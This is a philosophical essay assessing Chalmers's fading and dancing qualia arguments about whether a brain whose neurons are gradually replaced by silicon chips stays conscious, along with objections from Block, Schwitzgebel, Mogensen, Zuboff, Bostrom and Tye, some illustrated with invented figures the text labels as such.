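The third column follows from the supposition about Bill. While the backup is idle, it plays no part in your visual processing, so you go on seeing red. Once the silicon circuit takes over, you are just like Bill, apart from a disconnected piece of neural tissue, which Chalmers says the surgeon could destroy. The fourth column follows from the claim that organisation fixes judgement. Flipping the switch leaves your organisation as it would have been otherwise, so you cannot be startled, distracted or even slightly puzzled.

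As in the first argument, Chalmers stipulates that the circuits match and argues that two neighbours must differ noticeably. He draws on experience for the premise that a rational, attentive person can notice a large change in their experience. Without that premise, he says, we could not even be sure that our own experiences are stable while the molecules in our brains change. The argument also works against absent qualia, because the series from you to Robot must include two neighbours with noticeably different experiences, and flipping a switch between them would make your experience alternate between vivid and tepid.

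Chalmers concedes several loopholes. If a duplicate's experience differed only slightly from yours, say by 30 units on the imaginary scale, ten steps of 3 units could hide the change. The surgeon could take larger steps, but if she replaced half the brain at once, we might wonder whether the same person was still there to notice. Chalmers thinks colour experience more likely depends mainly on a small area, which the surgeon could replace in one go. If the two duplicates ran at very different speeds, their circuits would not work together unless someone first slowed one down or sped the other up. If being born in the Southern Hemisphere somehow made people see green where others see red, a switch would not reveal the difference, because it could not change where a person was born. Experiences at the unattended edge of the visual field might also change unnoticed. Chalmers regards all of these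 as possible but unmotivated, because it would be strange if material mattered to experience only in such special circumstances.

Chalmers is less cautious about the result of actually performing the experiment. He predicts that he would report a constant shade of red, and says that this evidence, though not a proof, would be hard to dispute seriously. But the matching circuits guarantee that report even if his experience dances. The report could count as evidence only if he would notice such a change, and the experiment would not test that premise.

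### How strong Chalmers takes the arguments to be

In 1995 Chalmers considered dancing qualia the stronger argument. He wrote that an opponent might just about accept Joe's case, but that the switch produces a striking change in experience while the person is paying attention. Mogensen, citing a note that Chalmers published in 2010, reports that Chalmers now thinks fading qualia is the stronger argument.

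The fading qualia argument is stronger in one respect. To notice the switch in the dancing qualia argument, you have to compare what you see now with what you remember seeing a moment ago, so an opponent could blame your failure to notice on your memory. Joe, in the fading qualia argument, is wrong about what he is experiencing now, and he stays wrong for as long as the experience lasts. However, the fading qualia argument needs the premise that experience does not vanish suddenly, and the dancing qualia argument can do without it. If experience went from vivid to absent at a single step, the systems on either side of that step would be a very good pair for the switch. But this helps less against sudden loss than it seems to, because the person would have no experience after the switch, so the premise about noticing would not apply to them.

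Chalmers settles for plausibility because he thinks claims about experience generally can't be proved. Nobody can even disprove the hypothesis that there is only one conscious being. He compares his stories to Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which quantum mechanics seems to imply that a cat is neither definitely alive nor definitely dead. Every interpretation of quantum mechanics has to account for the cat, and some have to accept less plausible consequences than others, but the cat doesn't show which interpretation is correct. In the same way, someone who believes in absent qualia can accept Joe as an implausible consequence of the view.

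Organisational invariance also has odd consequences. Chalmers extends his series from chips to tiny homunculi, one for each neuron. The homunculi then take on more tasks each and keep written records of each component's state, until a single homunculus does all the work with marks on paper, much like the man in Searle's Chinese room. Chalmers accepts that this system would have experiences, though the homunculus would not share them. Someone who finds such a conscious system harder to believe in than Joe can reverse the argument and conclude that people like Joe are possible. A plausibility argument cannot rule out this reversal, only show which odd conclusions a person has to choose between.

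### Zuboff's stronger claim

Chalmers says that a mismatch between experience and judgement would be implausible, but Zuboff claims that it would be a contradiction. In *What Is a Mind?*, Zuboff restates his gadget argument "without stipulation". He argues that *if* a gadget of the right kind replaced part of your brain, the rest of your mental activity would be the same, and that this would be absurd if your experience were different.

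Zuboff still needs the stipulation, because his claim about your mental activity is true only of gadgets that affect the rest of the brain as the original part did, but he has moved it into the "if" clause. A sceptic can accept that clause, since it mentions only the gadget's causal role. Zuboff never stipulates that experience stays the same, so he succeeds in that respect. Whether he can establish the conclusion depends on the claim of absurdity.

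To support it, Zuboff imagines a mad surgeon who overnight replaces only the left half of your visual cortex, which processes the right side of what you see, with a gadget. You then look at a printed page. If the gadget had altered your experience, the right side of the page might look metallic, or be missing altogether, while the left side looked normal. Yet you would treat the two sides as looking alike, and you could not even think that they differed. This is like the dancing qualia argument, except that the two experiences occur side by side instead of one after the other, so faulty memory can't explain why you miss the difference.

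Zuboff uses the case against people who believe in total inversion. He admits he can easily imagine someone whose reds and blues have been swapped from birth, with no effect on how they think or behave. But he argues that this could happen only if the look of a colour depended on something interchangeable in the brain, such as one chemical rather than another. The chemicals could then change places in half of the visual cortex, and the person would have clashing experiences without being able to notice the clash. This argument makes progress because a sceptic who accepts total inversion must also accept partial inversion, which is much harder to believe.

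But Zuboff has not shown that partial inversion is contradictory. He says that nobody could honestly report that both sides look alike *on the basis of* an experience in which they look completely different. That may be true, but the sceptic can say that the report is based instead on the pattern of signals that the gadget sends to the speech centre, and that the experience no longer has anything to do with it. This is strange in the same way that Joe's case is strange. To reject it, Zuboff must treat the introspection premise as a truth of logic, which Chalmers does not do.

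Zuboff also argues from evolution. Natural selection can only favour brains for what they do, so if the look of red depended on a chemical that made no difference to function, nothing would have kept that chemical in the right places. Zuboff says we should then expect our colour experiences to be disorderly, and they are not. However, a property can be orderly without being useful. Human blood is red throughout the body, although selection favoured haemoglobin for carrying oxygen and not for its colour. If the same genes build similar neurons in similar ways, the chemistry of colour vision could be just as consistent. The argument makes it somewhat less likely that qualia depend on details that make no difference to function, but does not rule this out.

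Zuboff qualifies his claim by imagining a whole brain replaced with an empty shell that sends out random signals, which by an enormous coincidence produce all the right speech and behaviour. He thinks the shell would have no mind, because nothing inside it carries out the brain's mental functions. Replacements must therefore preserve those functions, and replacing neurons one at a time is the safest way to do it. Like Chalmers, he relies on internal organisation and not on behaviour alone. He admits that the conflict between his argument and the apparent possibility of inverted colours has sometimes struck him as an unresolvable paradox, and he calls functionalism "by far the lesser of two apparent absurdities". This defends functionalism as the less absurd option, so it sounds more like Chalmers's plausibility argument than a proof.

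### Where the bridge premise comes from

Zuboff and Chalmers both infer the bridge premise from claims about judgement and introspection. In the fading qualia argument, every system between you and Robot has your organisation, and organisation fixes judgement, so they all judge that their experience is vivid. By the introspection premise, any of them that is conscious is roughly right. Each system therefore has either vivid experience or none. You have vivid experience, so if it cannot vanish in a single step, the next system has it too, and so on to Robot.

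If Robot is conscious without any neurons, then being made of neurons is not in R, the set of properties that consciousness depends on. Chalmers can repeat the argument for other materials, and for any other property that a duplicate might lack, to conclude that everything in R is also in F, the organisation he stipulated at the start. His premises do not include the claim that experience depends only on organisation, so someone who doubts that duplicates are conscious can examine each premise separately.

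The inference works only if "judgement" means the same thing throughout. If a judgement is just a state with a certain functional role, then systems with the same functional organisation make the same judgements by definition, and even Robot makes judgements. But the judgements we know to be reliable are our own, and we are usually conscious of making them. A sceptic might say that conscious judgement, like the experience it is about, could fade as chips replace Joe's neurons. Joe would then have the functional state without fully having the conscious judgement, and it would be less clear that he was wrong about anything.

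## Whether the premise about introspection already assumes the conclusion

Joe supports Chalmers's argument only if Joe's mind is in good working order. Critics' charge of circularity is most precise when it targets that phrase.

### What counts as a malfunction

According to Mogensen, Block (2023) denies in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* that Joe is healthy. Block thinks Joe does have a pathology, on a natural reading of "pathology", because the processes he uses to introspect are misfiring completely and lead him to judge that his experience is vivid when it is faint. Chalmers had argued that Joe's processes work as well as his own, since the two are functional isomorphs. Block answers that this begs the question. If experience depends on what a person is made of, someone could be functionally normal and still have broken introspection, so we cannot infer from Joe's functional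 organisation that his introspection is sound.

A car's fuel gauge has a similar ambiguity. Suppose a mechanic replaces the sensor in the tank with a device that always signals a full tank. The wiring and needle respond correctly to that signal, so an inspector who tests only the dashboard will find no fault, but a driver who runs out of petrol will say the gauge is broken. Chalmers judges Joe as the inspector judges the dashboard, while Block counts the link to the tank as part of the gauge. We can settle the matter for a car by looking in the tank, but nobody can look at Joe's experience in this way.

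So the introspection premise needs a definition of good working order, and two obvious ones fail. If it means being functionally normal, Joe qualifies by stipulation, but the premise then implies that no conscious being with a normal functional organisation is badly wrong about its experience. Since beings with the same organisation make the same judgements, it follows that every conscious being with your organisation has experiences about as vivid as yours. That is a large part of what Chalmers set out to prove, and someone who suspects that it matters what a being is made of has no reason yet to believe it. If good working order instead means that a person's introspection tracks their experience, the premise is trivially true, but we could not say that Joe is in good working order without first deciding that his experience has not faded.

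Chalmers's reply about blindness denial suggests a better definition of "good working order", because it appeals to Joe's coherent beliefs and sensible conversation. We could check these facts about his reasoning without knowing what experience depends on. Under this definition, the premise mentions neither organisation nor material, so a sceptic could believe it before considering silicon.

On this reading, Chalmers does not beg the question just by stating the premise, but he still needs a reason to think it holds for someone as unusual as Joe. Mogensen agrees that the argument's assumptions about introspection need to be stated more clearly and better supported. He adds that he would not be surprised if someone repaired the argument, because something bizarre is obviously going on in Joe's case.

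### Why a neutral reader might distrust Joe

Schwitzgebel (2024) argues in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* that people who already believe Robot's claims to have vivid experiences do not need Chalmers's argument. It is meant for neutral readers, who think that Robot may be conscious or may only look and sound conscious. These readers cannot start by assuming that Robot's reports are reliable. But the argument works only if they trust Joe's reports, which are exactly the same as Robot's.

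The series runs from system 0 (you) to system 100 (Robot). Suppose that if Robot has no experience, then system 70 has none either, while system 65 might still have a little. A neutral reader has to doubt what system 70 says about its experience, just as they doubt what Robot says. System 65 says the same things and has only slightly less silicon, so it is unclear why the reader should trust it. The reader could extend their trust in you towards Robot, or their doubt about Robot back towards you. Schwitzgebel sees nothing in the set-up that favours either direction.

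Chalmers can answer part of the objection that his premise about introspection assumes the conclusion, because the premise covers Joe, who is conscious, but not a Robot without experience. The reader would need a separate reason to think that a conscious person could be so wrong about their own experience.

Schwitzgebel imagines, as a deliberate oversimplification, that introspection takes place in a single module in the brain. The module sends a query to the visual areas at the back of the brain to check for a red experience, and forms a judgement from the signal that comes back. Now suppose that a surgeon has replaced those visual areas with chips chosen to return the same signals as the original neurons, and that the chips produce no red experience. The module is still biological and works normally, but it produces the mistaken judgement that there is a vivid red experience. If silicon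 cannot support experience, we should expect this error.

The real process is surely less tidy, as Schwitzgebel says, but the explanation does not require a module. The chips will send the usual signals to whatever processes lead to a person's reports about experience. Insisting that genuine introspection never goes wrong would not help Chalmers either, because a neutral reader would then wonder whether Joe is genuinely introspecting or only producing the words that introspection would have produced.

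This explanation doesn't undermine everyone's introspection if a red experience simply is a certain kind of activity in neural tissue. Your reports also result from signals between parts of your brain, but on this view your experience sends the signal, while in Joe a chip without the experience sends it. Someone who holds this view therefore has a principled reason to trust your reports and distrust Joe's. A dualist who thinks that experience never affects the brain has a weaker position, because on that view experience doesn't cause the report in either case. Such a dualist can only say that the laws linking experience to matter happen to make reports accurate in neurons and inaccurate in silicon.

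### What the record of accurate introspection supports

Chalmers bases the premise on everyday observation. He says that one of the most salient empirical facts about experience is that we can judge our own reasonably well. Many philosophers have trusted introspection even more. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, notes that people who doubt that other minds or the external world exist have usually made an exception for the basic features of their own current experience. He thinks this confidence is misplaced, but his objection to the fading qualia argument does not rely on that view.

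Even if the record is excellent, every accurate introspector in it had both a brain made of neurons and a normal functional organisation. The calculation below illustrates what follows from this, using figures invented for this report.

A person might assign probabilities to three views. On the organisation view, experience depends only on functional organisation, and healthy people judge their experience correctly 95 per cent of the time. On the material view, experience requires neurons, and healthy people with neurons judge it correctly 95 per cent of the time. On the unreliable view, nobody's introspection is better than tossing a coin. The person starts with probabilities of 30, 50 and 20 per cent, then learns that ten people have each judged their experience correctly. To update, the person multiplies each starting probability by the chance of that result on that view, then divides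 each product by the sum of all three so that the new probabilities add up to 100 per cent.

| View | Starting probability | Chance of ten correct judgements | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 30% | 0.599 | 0.1796 | 37.5% |
| Material | 50% | 0.599 | 0.2994 | 62.5% |
| Unreliable | 20% | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.04% |

The organisation view has risen from 30 to 37.5 per cent, and the material view has risen in the same proportion, both at the expense of the unreliable view. The odds between the organisation and material views are still 3 to 5, so the rise doesn't support Chalmers over the material view. Another million correct judgements from people with neurons wouldn't change these odds. Neither would building Joe and asking him, because on both views he is certain to call his experience vivid.

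The record therefore supports the claim that people *with neurons* who reason well are not massively wrong about their experience. Chalmers needs the same claim about anyone who reasons well, with or without neurons. Extending a claim in this way is often reasonable. Every accurate introspector so far was born on Earth, but nobody concludes that a child born on Mars would be wrong about its own headaches, because we have no reason to think that place of birth matters. The sceptic thinks that neurons might matter, and can explain how their absence would lead to error. Chalmers would need some further reason to treat neurons as irrelevant too.

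He replies that anyone who rejects the premise has to accept that a conscious being could be massively mistaken about its experience with no fault in its reasoning. How hard this is to accept depends on what a person already believed. Suppose someone thinks the material view is 62.5 per cent likely to be true, and is sure that if it is true, experience would fade as it does in Joe. To be consistent, they must think it at least 62.5 per cent likely that someone in Joe's position would be massively wrong. If they had always put the chance of such an error at about 5 per cent, their opinions conflict and they must change at least one of them.

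Revealing the conflict between trust in introspection and the material view is an achievement, and it explains why the story impresses people who had never connected the two. But the story does not show which one to give up. Someone who is very confident about introspection will become less confident in the material view. Block can reasonably doubt introspection instead, since he has grounds for taking the material view seriously and knows of no case in which introspection has been tested in a brain made partly of silicon.

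Ned Block has made a related complaint about the philosopher Michael Tye, who also thinks that a person would remain conscious while chips replaced their neurons. Ian Phillips's 2020 review of *Blockheads! Essays on Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness* quotes Block's 2019 reply to Tye. Block counted ten variants of the word "plausibility" in Tye's discussion and said that Tye appealed to it at every crucial point. An appeal to plausibility will persuade only readers who already find the same things plausible.

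### Patients who deny that they are blind

The premise would face a more serious objection if people with ordinary brains sometimes made Joe's kind of mistake. The most striking possible example is Anton syndrome, in which blind people insist that they can see. It usually follows damage to the visual cortex on both sides of the brain, which can cause blindness even when the eyes are healthy. Patients may walk into furniture, describe objects that are not there, and blame their mistakes on poor light or lost glasses.

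These patients may have no visual experience at all, which Chalmers considers likely. In that case, they are completely wrong about what they experience. But a patient might instead have vivid visual images and mistake them for sight. That patient would be right about having visual experiences but wrong to think they show the room. Observers have to choose between these interpretations largely on the basis of the patients' reports, whose reliability is in question.

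In his reply to Tye, Block used a different condition, in which people who are paralysed on one side of the body deny the paralysis. Phillips's review quotes him as calling it a "useful corrective" to the idea that experience and beliefs about experience cannot differ greatly. Here too, the obvious mistake is about whether an arm can move, not about experience. Patients are also mistaken about experience only if they have a false belief about it, such as believing they feel the arm moving when they do not. However, *Anosognosia, Schizophrenia, and Multiplicity*, a book chapter on whether consciousness can lose its unity, defines anosognosia, the general name for this kind of unawareness, as a condition in which patients do not know about fundamental changes in the contents of their own conscious states. If that description is right, people are sometimes massively wrong about their own experience.

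Chalmers answers that the belief-forming mechanisms of patients who deny their blindness are impaired, so that "anything goes". He is right that Joe differs from them, but "anything goes" overstates the damage. People who deny being blind or paralysed do not usually have unrelated delusions, and some talk sensibly about most other subjects. The fault can be fairly narrow, affecting mainly how a person keeps track of one ability. So a person can be badly wrong about their own condition without being generally irrational, which makes Joe's error somewhat less implausible than Chalmers suggests.

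These cases still don't show that such an error could occur without *any* change in functioning. Block says, in a remark that Schwitzgebel quotes with approval, that familiar cases "provide no precedent for such massive unreliability". But we should not expect to find a precedent even if errors like Joe's were possible, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are none. Patients come to a doctor's attention because something they say or do reveals the error, and nothing Joe says or does would reveal his. If a person's experience had faded while their functioning stayed the same, they would tell researchers that it was vivid, and the researchers would count them as accurate introspectors.

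### Changes that people fail to notice

The dancing qualia argument relies on the premise that a rational person who is paying attention can notice a large change in their experience. Research on *change blindness* bears on this premise more directly than Anton syndrome does. In one kind of experiment, two versions of a photograph alternate with a brief blank screen between them. Viewers can take a surprisingly long time to find a large difference, such as an object that appears and disappears. In a study by the psychologists Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin, an experimenter stopped pedestrians to ask for directions. Two people then carried a door between the experimenter and the pedestrian, and a second experimenter took the first one's place behind it. About half of the pedestrians kept giving directions without noticing that they were talking to someone else.

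These results involve at least one surprising mistake, but philosophers disagree about which. If we experience a scene in rich detail, people regularly miss large changes in their experience. If we experience only the few things we attend to, they may not be missing any change in experience, but everyone who believes their experience is rich is wrong. Chalmers's premise covers only things a person is attending to, so it doesn't quite rule out either mistake. The pedestrians are a harder case because they were looking at the stranger and talking to him, though they may have been attending to the route.

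Change blindness also differs from the switch in that viewers see the difference between the photographs as soon as someone points it out. In the dancing qualia story, no hint or effort would help you notice that red had become blue. Chalmers thinks this makes the supposed failure far stranger than any that psychologists have found, but Schwitzgebel finds it less surprising, because the surgeon has ensured that no trace of the difference reaches the rest of the brain. He compares it to looking at a red tree through a device that turns the red light green. Nobody would be surprised if you judged that the tree was green, even if your eyesight were excellent.

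Schwitzgebel also considers the possibility that a person experiences red whenever the introspective part of the brain represents red. The surgeon would then have to install the backup circuit in that part. After the switch, your experience would be different, but you would have no concept or memory that could pick out the difference. He thinks something similar happens when you blink and then see a slightly different shade of maroon without noticing. He concedes that a switch between red and green is a much larger change, so the comparison helps explain how you could fail to notice the switch but doesn't show that such failures would be common.

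Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) argue in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument* that the dancing qualia argument goes wrong before the question of noticing arises. They use the name CarboBob for a man whose original visual cortex is connected to the rest of his brain, and SiliBob for the same body and brain with a silicon visual cortex connected instead. CarboBob sees an apple as red, and after the switch SiliBob sees it as blue. There has been a change *of experience*, since SiliBob's experience differs from CarboBob's, but it does not follow that anyone has an *experience of change*. If you look at an apple and then give your place to a friend in tinted glasses, your friend's view differs from yours, but neither of you sees the apple change colour.

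Van Heuveln and colleagues agree that it would be very implausible for one person to see colours dance and report nothing, but they deny that Chalmers has shown that this would happen. Chalmers writes throughout of what "I" or "you" would see, which encourages readers to imagine a single observer receiving pictures from two cortices in turn. They do not insist that there are two people either. Whether CarboBob and SiliBob are one person depends on whether we identify people by their material or by their organisation, and relying on either answer here would beg the question. They ask instead whether the newly connected system would experience any change.

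It gives two main reasons for answering no. First, when you recall how something looked, your brain probably reconstructs the experience with some of the mechanisms you use for seeing. If those mechanisms are in the visual cortex, SiliBob will use silicon both to see the apple and to remember it, so he will see it as blue and remember it as having been blue all along. The second reason uses a version of the story in which flipping the switch replaces Bob's whole brain with a matching one made of the other material. The new brain would be in the same physical state whether or not an earlier brain had ever existed, so it is hard to see how the earlier brain's experiences could affect what SiliBob experiences now.

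The second reason is weaker than the first, because Chalmers keeps the replaced area small so that the patient remains one person, and swapping a whole brain removes this safeguard. The point about memory applies even when the area is small. It supports the suggestion that faulty memory could explain why you miss the switch, since the surgeon has changed what you use to remember. Faulty memory can't explain Joe's mistake in the fading qualia argument, so the case for organisational invariance rests more heavily on that argument.

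### What simplicity and generality add

If observations of introspection cannot separate the organisation view from the material view, we need another way to choose between them. Phillips challenges Block to explain why biology is the right level at which to look for the basis of experience. We know that creatures with brains have experiences, as Block can point out, but we also know that creatures made of elementary particles and systems that process information have them. Phillips suggests that, other things being equal, we should prefer the boldest and most general theory that fits the data. That would favour a theory stated in terms of psychological organisation over one that mentions neurons.

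A sceptic can weigh this consideration without first deciding whether silicon systems are conscious, so it is the kind of independent reason that Chalmers needs. In the invented example, suppose that generality doubles the odds of the organisation view against its rival. The odds of 3 to 5 become 6 to 5, and the view's probability rises from 37.5 to about 55 per cent, ignoring the tiny remainder. The factor of two is a matter of judgement, and a sceptic might choose a smaller one.

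A claim about brains of every possible material can also be wrong in more ways than a claim about neurons alone. The material view, that experience is a certain kind of neural activity, is not especially complicated, and it fits the accuracy of ordinary introspection without any extra assumption. Schwitzgebel concedes that it would be more elegant to treat you, Joe and Robot all as conscious beings who report their experience accurately. But he replies that the argument is meant for people who suspect that nature may be inelegant in this respect. They can admit that this treatment is more elegant and reasonably remain undecided.

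The molecules in a living brain change constantly, and there is no evolutionary reason for their properties to stay the same where function is unaffected. Chalmers thinks the only principled way to deny that these changes disturb our experience is to say that changes matter only when they alter the brain's organisation. A critic could answer that the new molecules are of the same chemical kinds as the old ones. But the critic must then say which kinds matter and how much of them a brain needs. Someone who says only that living neurons are special has not done this, and the omission is hard to overlook when a brain is half neurons and half chips.

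## What happens to experience in a half-replaced brain

Someone who thinks that experience requires neurons should be able to say what happens to a patient's experience when half of the patient's neurons are replaced. Chalmers gives two possible answers. Either experience vanishes when a single neuron is replaced, or it fades gradually. These cover every possibility only if there is always a definite fact about whether the patient is having an experience, and if experience can diminish only by becoming less vivid. Some critics reject one of these assumptions, while others accept sudden loss and argue that it isn't absurd. All these critics rely on some view about how experience depends on the brain.

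### A pattern that may or may not be brain activity

A word is vague if it has borderline cases. An adult of 150 cm is not tall and one of 200 cm is, but for some heights in between neither description seems right, and measuring more carefully wouldn't help. Many philosophers think that in these cases "she is tall" is neither true nor false (a *truth-value gap*). But epistemicists think that tallness begins at an exact height, which nobody can know.

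Mogensen applies this to the view that an experience is a certain pattern of activity in neural tissue, and adds that the pattern is holistic, meaning that it binds together neurons all over the brain. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene has gathered evidence that conscious experiences involve such brain-wide patterns, but he sees no reason why a simulation of them would not be conscious. His evidence therefore supports the claim that the pattern is holistic, but not the claim about neural tissue.

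As the surgeon installs the chips, the pattern of signals stays the same. But it becomes less and less clear whether this is *brain* activity, because nobody has settled how much of an active system must be neural tissue for it to count as a brain.

Some invented figures show how this helps the sceptic. Suppose there are 40 reasonable ways to make "brain activity" precise. The strictest requires that 70 per cent of the original neurons remain, the next requires 69 per cent, and so on down to 31 per cent. According to *supervaluationism*, one theory of truth-value gaps, a sentence is true if it is true on all 40 definitions, false if it is false on all 40, and otherwise neither. If your vivid experience of the basketball game is a pattern of brain activity, the series looks like this:

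| Neurons remaining | Definitions that count the pattern as brain activity | Does the patient have your vivid experience? |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 of 40 | Yes |
| 60% | 30 of 40 | Indeterminate |
| 50% | 20 of 40 | Indeterminate |
| 40% | 10 of 40 | Indeterminate |
| 20% | 0 of 40 | No |

For any two neighbouring patients, one per cent apart, the sentence "this one has the vivid experience and the next one doesn't" is true on at most one of the 40 definitions, so it is never simply true. In that sense, experience does not vanish suddenly. Some supervaluationists also say that a sentence is truer the more definitions it is true on, and in that sense experience dwindles by small steps.

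Experience does not fade in the way Chalmers describes, either. To see pale pink instead of red, Joe would need a different pattern of brain activity, and his organisation rules that out. Similarly, when the statue is halfway through turning from bronze to gold, it may be unclear whether it is still a bronze horse, but it is certainly not a bronze cow. It is therefore indeterminate whether Joe has your vivid experience, but he definitely has no fainter one.

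Joe may still be wrong when he insists that he is definitely conscious. But the introspection premise covers only conscious beings, so Robot's similar mistake doesn't trouble Chalmers, and Joe isn't determinately conscious either. Mogensen adds that the premise rests on observation, and nobody has observed an uncontroversial borderline case of consciousness to generalise from. This reply keeps the introspection premise, so it requires giving up less than Block's claim that Joe's introspection has broken down.

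### Fainter handwriting

Epistemicists cannot avoid the problem this way. On their view, one particular swap turns a pattern of brain activity into something else and ends vivid experience. Supervaluationists face a milder version of the problem. On each of the 40 definitions, some swap ends the experience, so the general claim that some swap ends it is true. Mogensen argues that sudden loss of this kind is not an objectionable consequence.

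He imagines writing the sentence "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" over and over, pressing more lightly each time, until the pencil leaves no sentence on the page. The handwriting gets fainter, but as long as there is a sentence to read, it describes equally bright socks.

An experience also represents things, such as a player's bright yellow jersey. Mogensen suggests that replacement might degrade the experience without changing what it represents, the way light pressure degrades the writing. The jersey would look bright until the experience was too degraded to represent anything, and then there would be no experience.

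This also explains why Joe would notice nothing. If you try to attend to your experience of a blue sky, you end up attending to the blue of the sky. Many philosophers conclude that people learn about their experiences mainly through what those experiences represent. Joe is right about what his experience represents, so on this view he isn't badly out of touch with it.

The comparison shows that a gradual cause can have an all-or-nothing effect without any strange law of nature. It is most convincing if experience *is* a kind of neural activity, because the end of experience is then no more mysterious than the end of the sentence. If experience is something additional, as Chalmers allows, there would still have to be a law of nature under which it stops at one particular degree of decay, and he finds that kind of law incredible.

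### A threshold in an equation

Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, defend sudden loss of experience without relying on vagueness. They argue that the important feature of a changing system is often the state it settles into, and that a tiny change in conditions can alter that state abruptly. For example, a book pushed slowly over the edge of a table lies flat until one more millimetre makes it fall.

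Mogensen describes the equation they use as an illustration:

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

Here H is the vividness of a person's experience, dH/dt is how fast it is changing, and L corresponds to the number of active neurons, on a scale that extends below zero. Vividness stops changing when dH/dt is zero, which is always the case at H = 0. Dividing the right-hand side by H shows that any other such value must satisfy L + H² − H⁴ = 0, so H² = (1 ± √(1 + 4L)) / 2. The plus sign gives a stable value, to which vividness returns after a small disturbance. When L is between −0.25 and 0, the minus sign gives an unstable value, below which vividness falls to zero.

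| L | Where vivid experience settles |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 |
| 0 | 1.00 |
| −0.10 | 0.94 |
| −0.20 | 0.85 |
| −0.25 | 0.71 |
| −0.26 | 0 |

Below −0.25, the number under the square root is negative, so zero is the only value left. A patient just above this threshold has fairly vivid experience, and losing a few more neurons ends it.

Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think vividness obeys an equation like this. They say only that Chalmers should not assume otherwise. This is a serious weakness if they are trying to explain what happens to Joe, but a smaller one if they are trying to show that Chalmers relies on an assumption he hasn't defended.

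He also objects that vividness still passes through every value as it falls. At L = −0.26, it takes about 24 units of time to fall from 0.71 to 0.1, and the equation does not fix the length of a unit, which could be a millisecond or a week. During the fall, the patient shares your organisation and still describes a vivid game, as Joe does. Some fading also happens before the threshold. If a healthy brain has an L of 2, vividness has halved by the time L reaches −0.25.

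According to Mogensen, only the stability of certain values of H changes abruptly, and stability is arguably not a magnitude. The abrupt change would then not contradict Chalmers's claim that laws of nature make one magnitude depend smoothly on another. This argument seems to overlook that the value at which vividness settles is also a magnitude, and it drops from 0.71 to zero. However, the equation makes the drop sudden only if we ignore the time it takes, and Joe's error matters for as long as it lasts.

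### Less of the same experience

Experience might also decrease in quantity without becoming less vivid. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues that two brains in exactly the same painful state have two experiences rather than sharing one. Otherwise, there would be nothing wrong with putting a second brain in pain if an identical brain was already suffering somewhere. So there can be more or less of an experience even when its quality stays the same.

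Bostrom then argues that the quantity of experience need not be a whole number. He assumes that a computer running a suitable program would be conscious, and imagines building one from unreliable parts. A logic gate, for example, might give the right output with a probability of only 99 per cent. Suppose every part happens to give the right output throughout a run. The computer has run the program if its parts are almost perfectly reliable, but has only matched it by coincidence if their outputs are pure chance.

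Bostrom suggests that a computer between these extremes might have a fraction of an experience, such as 0.85 of one. If the experience is a pain, it hurts just as much, but there is less of it, in the way that there is less pain when one person suffers than when two do. The alternatives are less plausible. It would be arbitrary to pick a level of reliability at which the whole experience appears, and a less reliable computer wouldn't have only some parts of the experience, since every part of the program ran equally well.

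Suppose Joe has half as much experience as you in this sense. Red looks just as bright to him, so he has no difference to notice and no false beliefs about his experience. Bostrom thinks this undermines Chalmers's argument, though he adds that organisational invariance might still be plausible on other grounds.

However, the example of the unreliable computer gives no reason to think that Joe is in this position. His chips are as reliable as the neurons they replaced, and if Bostrom's assumption about computers is right, a silicon brain could be fully conscious. A sceptic would need a separate reason to think that the quantity of experience depends on the proportion of neurons.

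Mogensen asks what happens at the end of the series. If lowering the quantity of experience always preserves its quality, Robot is conscious. If the quality is preserved only until the final swap, vivid experience disappears suddenly. That may be harmless, because if the quantity has already fallen to a thousandth of its original level, the final swap removes only that thousandth.

### Whether consciousness can have borderline cases

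Mogensen's main escape requires that it can be indeterminate whether someone has any experience at all. Many philosophers, including Chalmers, find this hard to accept. Tye (2023), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Panpsychism*, challenges readers to imagine such a case. If a dentist starts drilling before the anaesthetic has fully worked, you may be unable to say whether you feel pain or pressure, but you definitely feel something. If you strain to hear a very faint tone, you may not know whether you hear it, but if you don't, you hear silence, which Tye counts as an experience. In support, he cites an experiment in which people judged one long silence to be longer than two short silences with the same total length, an illusion that also occurs with sounds.

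Tye's examples all concern people who are awake and definitely conscious of something. They show that one kind of uncertainty is not a borderline case of consciousness, but they don't rule out borderline cases elsewhere. The challenge to imagine a borderline case may also be unfair, because imagining a state from the inside means imagining what it is like, and therefore imagining it as an experience.

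Tye acknowledges a serious problem for his view that consciousness is sharp. The physical processes that scientists have proposed as its basis, such as a rhythm of roughly 40 cycles a second among neurons or the broadcasting of information to many systems in the brain, are all vague, and something sharp cannot be identical to something vague. *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, a review of Tye's 2021 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, also argues that these processes come in degrees, so any exact cut-off would be arbitrary. According to Schwitzgebel's blog post *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021), Tye used to think that consciousness was vague. He now concludes that its basic ingredient is a fundamental feature of the smallest physical things.

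Those who don't want to attribute anything like consciousness to electrons have a reason to accept borderline cases of consciousness. Mogensen notes that humans evolved from single-celled organisms by small steps, and finds it incredible that one step separated the first conscious creature from its unconscious parents. *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience* (2021) describes a popular view on which experience is simply what perceiving, remembering and acting are like "from the inside". Experience would then have emerged gradually as those abilities evolved. *The Negative Semantic Argument*, a blog post about the broadcasting theory, adds that drawing an exact boundary would be "a stipulation, not a discovery".

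Chalmers cannot simply assume that consciousness is sharp. The term "brain activity" is vague, so if consciousness were sharp, it could not be a kind of brain activity, and the sceptic's view would be false before any neurons were replaced. Mogensen reasonably calls the assumption of sharpness close to begging the question. It would also be a problem for functionalists, since it can be just as unclear whether a system has the right functional organisation as whether it has enough neurons.

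Even if Tye is right about borderline cases, the comparison with handwriting can still be made. An epistemicist thinks that "brain activity" has an exact boundary that nobody can locate, and consciousness could have an exact boundary at the same place.

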